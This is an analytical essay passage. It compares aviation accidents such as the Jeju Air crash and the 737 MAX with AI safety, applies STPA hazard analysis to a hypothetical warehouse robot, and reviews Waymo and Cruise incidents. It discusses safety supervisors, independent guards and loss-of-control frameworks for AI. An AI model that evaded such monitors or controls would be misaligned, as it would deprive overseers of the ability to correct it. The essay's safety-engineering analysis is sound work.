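Investigators found traces of a bird strike in both engines. In 2025, the accident board planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). The board withdrew the announcement after protests from the victims' families. The families and the airline's pilots' union accused the board of neglecting other causes, including the concrete structure. If the board was right, the accident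 resembled Kegworth, where the pilots also shut down the wrong engine. But both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the crash, so investigators have no recording of what the pilots saw and said during the landing.

The airport was already hazardous before the birds hit the engines. International standards call for equipment near a runway to break easily if an aircraft hits it. In May 2024, the airport's own operating manual had warned that the structure the aircraft later hit was too close to the end of the runway, and had recommended a review. A simulation study for the government concluded that everyone on board would have survived if the structure had been absent or breakable. Soon after the crash, aviation editor Geoffrey Thomas had argued that without the structure, the aircraft might have hit something else further on.

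Part of the missing control was therefore at the regulator. *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026) reports that police accuse seven Transport Ministry officials of knowingly issuing false statements that the localiser complied with the rules. Police say colleagues urged caution before the statements went out. They have found no message or recording showing that anyone ordered the officials to omit unfavourable rules, and no evidence that the minister was directly involved.

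By late August 2026, the accident board had not announced a formal cause, and police were investigating 74 people while they waited for its findings. There was still dispute over why the landing gear was not down, how the pilots handled the engines and how much importance to give the concrete structure. The board was part of the Transport Ministry at the time of the crash, which made it awkward for the board to judge the ministry's decisions. It is now under the Prime Minister, and iNews24 reported that its new chair had promised a faster and more independent investigation.

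Other controls have been slow to improve. Edaily's *제주항공 참사 이듬해에도 증원 ‘0’…항공안전감독관 4년간 제자리* (2026) reports that the ministry added no posts for airline safety inspectors in the year after the crash. Officials had issued more than 2,200 corrective orders and recommendations to Korean airlines since 2022, but could not easily tell whether the airlines had fixed the problems on time. In November 2026, the government announced a dedicated airport-safety unit and a merger of scattered air traffic control functions, according to Edaily's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026).

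### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The engines worked in both 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing gave the 737 larger engines that burned less fuel. They sat further forward and higher than the old ones, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The new engines were better by the usual commercial measure, but in accommodating them designers introduced a new hazard elsewhere in the aircraft. This is a difficult case for LeCun's view that improving an engine also makes it safer.

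MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS activated again. The software met its specification, which allowed false readings from one sensor to move the stabiliser repeatedly. However, these were not pure component interaction accidents, because a component had also failed.

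The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had assumed that a crew would quickly recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser and switch off its electric controls. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done so, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. But they did not fully report what had happened, so the next crew started without a useful warning.

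After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric controls, but they were flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Several organisational controls had failed before either flight. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without fully updating its safety analysis. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not properly understand the final design. Boeing also wanted to avoid a simulator training requirement, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

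After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Regulators and Boeing did eventually learn from the failures, but the first crash had already given regulators a reason to stop the flights.

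### UPS Flight 2976, 2025

UPS Flight 2976 is the clearest recent example of why component integrity matters. On 4 November 2025, an MD-11 freighter lost its left engine and the pylon joining it to the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft barely left the ground before it crashed and burned, killing the three crew members and more than ten people on the ground.

The NTSB found fatigue cracks in the part that held the rear of the pylon to the wing. Nothing in its early findings suggested that the crew had caused the separation. A sound pylon mount would have saved the crew, but better training probably would not have, because the aircraft was already committed to taking off.

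The mount's history also raises questions about feedback from earlier failures. In 2011, Boeing told operators about four failures of a bearing component in the same type of mount, on three aircraft. It recommended inspections and offered a newer bearing, but said a failure would not endanger the flight. The UPS aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, and the next detailed inspection of the mount was not due until about 29,000. The importance of the earlier failures was far easier to see after the crash than in 2011, but the purpose of such reports is to find dangerous faults while they still look minor.

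An operator can also receive a warning and not act on it. The FAA's 2021 review lists a 2011 accident in which an engine came off a four-engined jet about 20 feet above the ground and struck the engine beside it. The operator had not done the work the manufacturer recommended in a service bulletin. Fire destroyed the aircraft, but all three crew members survived.

### What made flying safer

Leveson argues that many of aviation's most effective safety improvements were social and organisational. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that the overall worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

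Between 1982 and 1991, about one flight in 25 million had a severe uncontained engine failure. Over roughly the same period, Barnett's estimate of a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 750,000 to one in 1.3 million. By a rough calculation, uncontained failures would have accounted for only about 3% to 5% of that risk even if every severe one had killed everyone on board. Eliminating them could therefore not have produced most of the later improvement in passenger safety.

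This calculation leaves out other engine trouble, and the two sets of figures cover somewhat different fleets. It also starts long after jets had replaced the much less reliable piston engines on most large airliners. Better engines probably improved safety more during that change than afterward, though they continued to prevent emergencies that crews might have mishandled. LeCun is right that engineers made an important contribution, but by the 1980s most of the remaining risk came from causes other than the engines.

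Some later gains came from changes in how people worked. In 1978, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior staff to speak up and captains to listen. Confidential reporting systems also let pilots disclose mistakes with less fear of punishment.

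Other gains came from new equipment, which makes it difficult to divide the credit between engineers and organisations. For example, ground proximity warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into a hillside. These systems don't make the engines more reliable, and they save lives only if the airline has trained its pilots to pull up without first checking whether the warning is real.

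## Applying system safety to an objective-driven AI

Several researchers have applied Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI, and a few engineers have begun to use STPA, her hazard-analysis method, on machines that contain AI. Most of this work concerns existing AI, but analysts can also use STPA on a machine of LeCun's design to ask what could still go wrong if its planner worked perfectly.

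### Safety beyond the model

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He argues that engineers cannot make an AI system safe through the model's design alone, because harm also depends on who uses its output and on the institutions around them. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can try to remove bias from the predictions, but if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, those arrests become training data for the next version.

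Dobbe argues that a controller needs four things to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and an adequate model of it. He uses these conditions to explain a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, helped by a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Officials relied on illegitimate data, and the system had no safeguards and no model of what a false accusation would do to a family. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The conditions fit this case well, but they are general enough to fit almost any disaster in hindsight, so a better test is whether they help someone find a hazard in advance.

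In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe criticised the first full International AI Safety Report. Its glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which he thinks describes a model's reliability. He notes that an accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if its owners use it to single out a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can use them safely because they get live updates and train for sudden changes. These examples don't show how often systems are reliable but unsafe or safe but unreliable, nor how much of the harm from AI comes from models that don't work well enough.

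Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. Suppose someone asks an LLM to write an email that reminds a colleague of a deadline and asks them to open an attachment. An honest office worker and a fraudster could send the same message. The danger is in the attachment, which the LLM has no access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

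They accept that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that a model should refuse to produce a few kinds of content whatever the context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. LeCun's machine might know more about its surroundings than an LLM does, because it would have sensors and a world model. This would help prevent accidents, but a malicious user could still hide the relevant facts from it.

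Kroll, Smart and colleagues made the broadest version of the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026). They argue that AI developers mistake good benchmark scores for safety. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) One of their examples is an American program that helped to decide which patients should receive extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past healthcare. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had measured costs perfectly. The developers had been concerned about bias but missed this source of it.

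Most of the evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* comes from past disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kroll and colleagues find similar faults in the organisations involved and in AI companies, such as constant rush and staff who hide bad news. But plenty of organisations are rushed and secretive without having a disaster, so we can't tell from these cases how much such faults raise the risk. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss the dangers of hypothetical future AI, which is the kind LeCun is talking about.

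### A hazard analysis of the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot from the discussion of guardrails is a good test case. Suppose its planner always finds the plan that best meets its task objective while respecting every guardrail. Suppose also that its world model predicts accurately under the conditions the manufacturer specified, which include a dry concrete floor and nobody working in the sensors' blind spots. The robot is then perfectly reliable, so any loss must come from how it is combined with everything around it.

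The people affected would want to avoid two losses above all: death or injury, and damage to the building or the goods. A short analysis can start with two hazards:

- **H1:** A robot is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person.
- **H2:** A robot or its load is blocking an escape route.

Five controllers share the job of preventing these hazards. The regulator sets rules for the manufacturer and the site operator, and learns about problems from inspections and accident reports. The manufacturer designs the robot, writes its guardrails and instructions, and receives fault reports. The site operator, the company that runs the warehouse, gives the robots their objectives and a map marking any closed areas. It sees delivery figures every hour but hears about near misses only if someone reports them. The floor staff, who are the robot's users, can pause and restart it. The robot controls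 its wheels and lifting gear using feedback from its sensors.

Here is one example of each of STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The site operator does not mark the floor by a fire exit as off limits | H2 |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | A worker presses "resume" while a colleague is kneeling in a blind spot | H1 |
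| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The site operator lets the robots return to full speed before anyone has tested a new floor coating | H1 |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The closure of an aisle for repairs ends while fitters are still under the shelves | H1 |

The robot blocks the fire exit because its objective omits a hazard. When the loading bay is full, the robot has to leave its pallet somewhere else. The nearest clear space is in front of the exit, and the next nearest is 40 metres away. The task cost rises with distance and no guardrail covers exits, so the robot leaves the pallet by the exit. A worse planner might leave pallets all over the building, but this one will block the same exit every time the bay is full.

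Nobody marked the exit on the map because the manufacturer did not know the layout of each customer's building and left fire safety to the site operator, who assumed that the robot's guardrails already covered it. The fire inspector came on a quiet morning, when the bay was empty and the exit was clear. In Dobbe's terms, the robot's goal lacked a safety constraint, but the mistake was in how the two companies had divided the work. The manufacturer could prevent this mistake by listing the hazards its guardrails do not cover and requiring each customer to enter the building's fire plan before the robots will start.

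In the second example, a worker misunderstands what the robot will do. The manufacturer intended pressing the "resume" button to confirm that the blind spots are empty. The worker thinks the button only ends a pause and that the robot will check for people itself, which is reasonable because the worker has watched it stop for people dozens of times. When the worker presses the button, the robot starts moving with someone in its path whom its sensors cannot detect.

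After an accident, the company might well blame the worker for not reading the manual. Kroll and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a larger system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. They also quote advice from 1915 that if safety depends on a worker doing something, the machine should not run until it is done. The manufacturer could put the button where the worker can see the whole aisle, including the blind spots, and make it impossible to restart the robot from anywhere else. This would prevent more accidents than adding another line to the manual.

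The floor coating is a change at the site that never reaches the manufacturer. The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops in 1 metre. The manufacturer therefore set it to brake when a person is 1.2 metres ahead. The new coating is easier to clean but halves the grip, so the robot now needs 2 metres. It would still be moving at about 1.3 metres per second, roughly walking pace, when it reached the person.

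The contractor who laid the coating did not know that the robots depended on the floor's grip. The site operator considered the work routine maintenance, and the manufacturer had not asked customers to report such changes. The missing control is a rule that the robots must run slowly after any change to the floor, lighting or layout until someone has retested them and told the manufacturer. The manufacturer could also program the robots to compare their actual and predicted stopping distances and report any difference. This second fix is the kind of improvement LeCun has in mind, but the manufacturer needs a reason to add it, which an analysis like this could provide before anybody is hurt.

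A real analysis would cover far more control actions and involve people who know the site. Even this short one reveals several hazards that better planning would not remove.

### What a controllable machine passes on

LeCun wants machines to be controllable. In a February 2026 post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, he writes that they should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with the guardrails among those goals. He also told Manyika that even if AI becomes better at research than scientists, "we will still be their boss". Controllability is valuable because most of the remedies above work only if the robots obey the people applying them, but an obedient machine also carries out its bosses' mistakes and bad intentions.

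The closed aisle is an example of a mistake. The site operator expected the repairs to finish at four o'clock and set the closure to end then, but the job overran and the robots returned at four. The fitters knew they were still under the shelves but could not extend the closure. Factories commonly prevent this kind of accident by having each fitter attach a personal lock to the machine's power switch, so that nobody can restart it until every fitter has removed their own. The warehouse could do the same by keeping the aisle closed until every fitter has signed out of it.

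Now suppose a manager suspects that staff are stealing goods through the fire exit and orders the robots to keep pallets in front of it. A human forklift driver might refuse, or tell somebody. LeCun proposes that machines should obey people unless this would hurt others. That rule might stop the robots, but only if their cost function gave enough weight to an unlikely fire. If there is a fire on one day in 10,000, blocking the exit for a day adds very little to the average predicted harm.

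A stronger control is to let the site operator add guardrails but never remove the manufacturer's, which should include keeping the path to every exit clear. Staff also need a way to report a blocked exit to the fire inspector without going through the manager. Adding guardrails can still cause trouble, because a robot left with no permitted plan might stop in front of an exit.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange between Yoshua Bengio and LeCun. Bengio worried that someone might unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, even if engineers had found ways to keep AI under control. He wrote that the interests of powerful people and companies can conflict with the common good, and that AI could give them more power. In the warehouse, the manufacturer and the inspector can limit what a bad manager does. But if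 the manufacturer itself has bad intentions, the regulator has to be able to stop it, which is much harder when the company is rich and the regulator does not understand the machine.

### Supervisors and independent guards

Gianpiero Negri, who leads Amazon Robotics' safety centre, presented *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* at MIT in March 2026. It includes an STPA of a very similar robot, which carries goods at up to 2 metres per second in a space it shares with people. Negri identified nine unsafe control actions and gave nine examples of how they might arise. Most of the examples involved flaws in the robot's process model rather than broken hardware.

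In one scenario, staff wear yellow vests unlike the clothing in the vision system's training data, and the robot fails to stop for them. In another, a system designed for 20 robots has to handle 50. No part fails, but the robot's response delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, the robot would travel 36 centimetres in that time, up from about 4. A third scenario puts 15 people and eight robots in the same area. Every component stays within its specification, but the combined delay reaches 116 milliseconds, and Negri requires the robot to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds nearly always.

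His solution is a safety supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It would monitor for unfamiliar inputs, slow responses and failing sensors, and predict what might happen next. Depending on the risk, it could slow the robot, change its mode or stop it. The original design could only continue normally or make an emergency stop, and the human operator received only periodic logs. With the supervisor, the operator would see live measures of how well the AI was working.

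Negri concludes that the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but nobody had yet shown this in a warehouse. Simulations were continuing, and Amazon still had to schedule a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month trial with 120. One requirement is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. The human operator is the highest level in Negri's control structure. The supervisor could help keep robots out of a restricted area, but somebody would still have to decide to restrict the space by the fire exit.

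The supervisor resembles an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI in general in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They think engineers cannot understand the inside of a trained model well enough to justify great confidence in it, so developers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. For the warehouse robot, one such system might be a laser scanner that cuts the power whenever any solid object is too close, without identifying the object.

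Unlike LeCun's guardrails, the scanner would not depend on the planner's world model. Suppose the world model fails to detect someone on one crossing in 1,000, and the scanner fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail on about one crossing in 10 million. As with jet engines, a shared cause such as thick dust could still cause both to fail at once.

One drawback of the scanner is that it would also stop the robot for a cardboard box. A guard would probably need AI to tell a box from a person, so it would share some of the weaknesses it was meant to protect against. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is a problem for many machines that move among people. They suggest layers of protection, in which simpler guards back up the guards that use some AI.

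They also warn against taking Leveson's distinction too far. Many recent disasters came from interactions between working parts, but AI components still fail often enough to be a major source of danger. The analysis of the warehouse robot set this problem aside by assuming a perfect planner. A real manufacturer would have to both improve the planner and examine the system around it.

### STPA beyond robots

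In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three very different AI systems: a Dutch program to warn doctors of serious infections in premature babies; a Canadian system, still in development, that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes; and image generators that artists used to plan videos. They found that the four steps of STPA worked for all three but had to be adapted, and they turned the changes into a guideline called PHASE.

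One change concerns who is in control. The infection warning is officially only advice to doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the program in effect controls them. The analysts' diagram has to show this. The same could happen in a warehouse if the robots' schedule determined how fast people had to work.

A machine can also gain abilities after people have started to use it. Suppose a software update allows the warehouse robot to open doors. A closed door no longer protects the staff in the corridor, even if the update works perfectly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses this problem with a safety constraint that requires safeguards to always match or exceed the abilities of the AI in use. If the AI's abilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the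 AI can do. The rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the new ability in time.

Rismani and colleagues show that a careful analyst can apply STPA to AI. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it does not show that ordinary company staff would find the same hazards, or that finding them would prevent harm.

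### Objections to using STPA for AI

The first step of STPA is to agree on the losses to prevent. This is easy for an airliner, because everyone wants to avoid a crash, but much harder for many uses of AI. Rismani and colleagues listed a loss of creativity among the possible harms of image generators, but some artists would say that these tools make them more creative. In the warehouse, staff might object to robots that film them all day, while the company might see the recordings as a safety measure. Analysts can use STPA to record such disagreements, but not to settle them. LeCun's guardrails raise the same difficulty.

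The analysts also need to know where the system ends, and a general-purpose AI may have thousands of uses. If one use involves 20 control actions, checking each in four ways means asking 80 questions before anyone looks for causes. For 1,000 such uses, that makes 80,000 questions. Rismani and colleagues dealt with this by studying one use of an image generator. An organisation that deploys an AI could likewise analyse only its own uses, which it probably knows better than the developer does. But a small company may have nobody who can carry out the analysis.

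Dobbe goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggesting that simpler, specialised models may be the better choice where lives are at stake. Using them would make the analysis manageable, but it would sacrifice much of the appeal of LeCun's machine, which he wants to plan in situations that nobody prepared it for. A hospital could reasonably accept a less flexible machine for giving insulin. The case is weaker for a household robot, which would be of little use if it could do only a few fixed tasks.

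The most serious objection is the lack of evidence that STPA reduces accidents with AI. Analysts have only recently started applying it to AI, and the published work is mostly proposals and case studies. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one set of analyses, by Jatho and colleagues, that found previously unrecognised hazards in a system for monitoring prescriptions and in police use of face recognition. But finding a hazard does not ensure that anyone acts on it, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

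Evidence is scarcest for very advanced AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's methods to study how people might lose control of AI. They do not try to solve alignment, and their framework covers only simple control systems, without multiple AI agents or self-improving machines. They say there can be no evidence yet on whether the framework would work for AI as capable as people. LeCun's guardrails lack such evidence for the same reason.

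### LeCun's reply

LeCun's best answer to all this is that people can correct the objectives when problems appear. In the 2019 debate, he agreed that good objectives are hard to design and wrote that there would be mistakes, as when "early jetliners lost wings" and early cars had no seat belts. He said people need a mechanism for changing the objectives quickly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, later stopped maximising time spent in the app, and had taken measures against clickbait. He added that machines should be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, whereas laws and education influence people only indirectly.

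Fast software updates are a strong reply to the warehouse analysis. Once the manufacturer knows about the blocked exit, it can send a new guardrail to every robot it has sold, perhaps overnight. An airline that discovers a weak engine part has to take aircraft out of service to replace it, and retraining thousands of pilots can take years. If AI developers can fix faults this much faster, they can tolerate missing more of them at first, as long as the early failures are small.

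The AI researcher Stuart Russell thought the Facebook example supported his side. LeCun had said that people would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell answered that Facebook had done so with a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. He wrote that it was fortunate the company could change the objective, but that the company was itself trying to maximise profit and nobody could switch that off. Both were partly right, because Facebook did correct its objectives, but only after using them on a huge number of people, and it decided for itself when the problem was bad enough to fix.

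Fast updates can also spread a new mistake quickly. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a faulty update to a widely used security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. A robot manufacturer could reduce this risk by trying each new guardrail at a few sites first, although the other sites would have to wait for the fix.

In the same debate, LeCun wrote that the problems Russell described were problems of law, economics and ethics, and of controlling complex systems in which many agents interact, and had nothing to do with AI as such. Leveson could agree with nearly all of that. A mechanism for changing objectives when faults appear is a control loop, and it needs feedback as well as the power to make changes. LeCun explained how engineers would change the robots' objectives, but not how they would learn of a blocked fire exit in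 a warehouse that has never had a fire. The manufacturer would need staff who report hazards before anyone is hurt, and a site operator that passes the reports on even when it would rather keep the robots running.

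## Self-driving cars as a test of both views

A driverless taxi does much of what LeCun's warehouse robot would do, but on public roads. Its software uses learned models to recognise the people and vehicles around it and predict where they will go. It then looks for a path that brings the passenger closer to the destination while obeying traffic law and keeping clear of everyone else. The companies publish little about how their planners weigh these aims, and LeCun wants a far more general world model than a taxi needs. But no other machine this close to his design has had as much public use. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has nearly 4,500 driverless cars and operates in 15 American metropolitan areas.

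### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human estimate starts from police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in each area, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers then give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. On this basis, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human injury-crash figure to account for the estimated 32% of these crashes that are not reported to police.

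| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are rough, because they allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

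The reductions are too large for chance to explain, and the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the allowance for unreported crashes. The serious-injury figure is less robust because it depends on so few crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the others as unknown. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

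Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about Waymo's fatal crash rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of jet engines, even 271 million miles without a death would show only that Waymo's rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

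Waymo chose the comparison and supplied the mileage, so outside checks are important. One such check uses insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo's advantage is therefore not just a result of comparing it with old cars. The work is not fully independent, because three people who wrote its first stage also co-wrote one of Waymo's own comparisons.

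*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, so it doesn't need company mileage. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding collisions at junctions, these should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The results agree in direction with Waymo's, which show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions. This method cannot show whether the overall crash rate is low, because a company could have the same mix and far more crashes.

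### Faults that surfaced in service

Waymo reports its recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Most of the faults in these reports have not hurt anyone, so they barely affect the crash figures.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. The new predictions and this feature together sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to treat itself as an obstruction and drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, mentions no broken part. The danger came from how two functions combined, as in the accidents that interest Leveson.

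Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. By 17 November, every car had software that prioritized waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way. The cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so they covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks after the faulty version became widespread. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, a small test fleet could easily have missed the fault.

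Schools in Austin reported five more incidents that November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026, a Waymo car in the city stopped for a school bus and messaged remote staff to ask whether the bus's signals were active. An employee in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles passed the bus. A better planner would not have helped much, because the car had stopped correctly and then acted on the employee's wrong answer.

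In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company has refused the Austin schools' request to keep its cars away while children are arriving and leaving. That restriction would protect children even if the software still had undiscovered faults.

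Waymo did impose restrictions of this kind elsewhere. In April 2026, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but kept going, although the water was too deep to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says Waymo responded that day by keeping its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a lasting fix.

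Freeway construction zones were harder for Waymo's cars, which entered closed areas 13 times in April and May 2026, in Phoenix and around San Francisco. In some cases the software did not recognise the closure, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, much as a badly weighted guardrail could send the warehouse robot through an occupied aisle. Waymo suspended freeway trips, changed the priorities and the recognition software, and resumed service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

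Between 1 October and 9 November, the cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused injury. On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic. Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It later recalled all 4,488 cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had finished a remedy for only one of the faults.

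LeCun could fairly present most of this as his method at work. Faults appeared, engineers changed the software within weeks, and almost nobody got hurt. But the school-bus fault also began with a software update, so frequent revision created a hazard as well as removing one. School staff and police, who do not work for Waymo, were among those who noticed that corrections had failed. The crash comparison could not have revealed the freeway problem, because it leaves out freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car helped cause them.

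### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, had a much worse failure. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. In January 2024, Cruise filed the law firm's report with one of those regulators, along with a technical analysis by another firm (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

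The Cruise car had detected the woman more than half a minute before the collision. As she crossed its lane, it more than doubled its speed because its learned prediction model calculated that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The Cruise software predicted paths for her and that car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It lost track of her after the other car hit her.

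Cruise later said that its car "unavoidably" struck her, but the technical analysis found that the car would not have touched her if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Few human drivers could have reacted so quickly, but fast reactions are supposed to be one of the technology's advantages.

After the impact, the car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and its designers had programmed it to leave the traffic lane after a collision and stop out of the way, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for as much as 100 feet, but it stopped early because a wheel was slipping. The software had still not identified her, although one camera showed her legs the whole time.

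The designers had assumed that a car blocking traffic was more dangerous than a car moving after a crash. This is often true when two vehicles have sideswiped each other, and Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that stalled and blocked streets. But moving after a crash was safe only if the software knew where everyone was. Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a crash an "insane hypothetical", and Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

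The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. Leveson's distinction fits the case well, because the car carried out a manoeuvre its designers intended, but in circumstances that made it disastrous. Better components would also have helped. A system that kept track of a person hidden beside its bumper could have prevented the dragging, and Koopman lists weak tracking and prediction among the main technical causes.

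Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened. If the car had waited for them, they could have kept it still.

### How Cruise lost its permits

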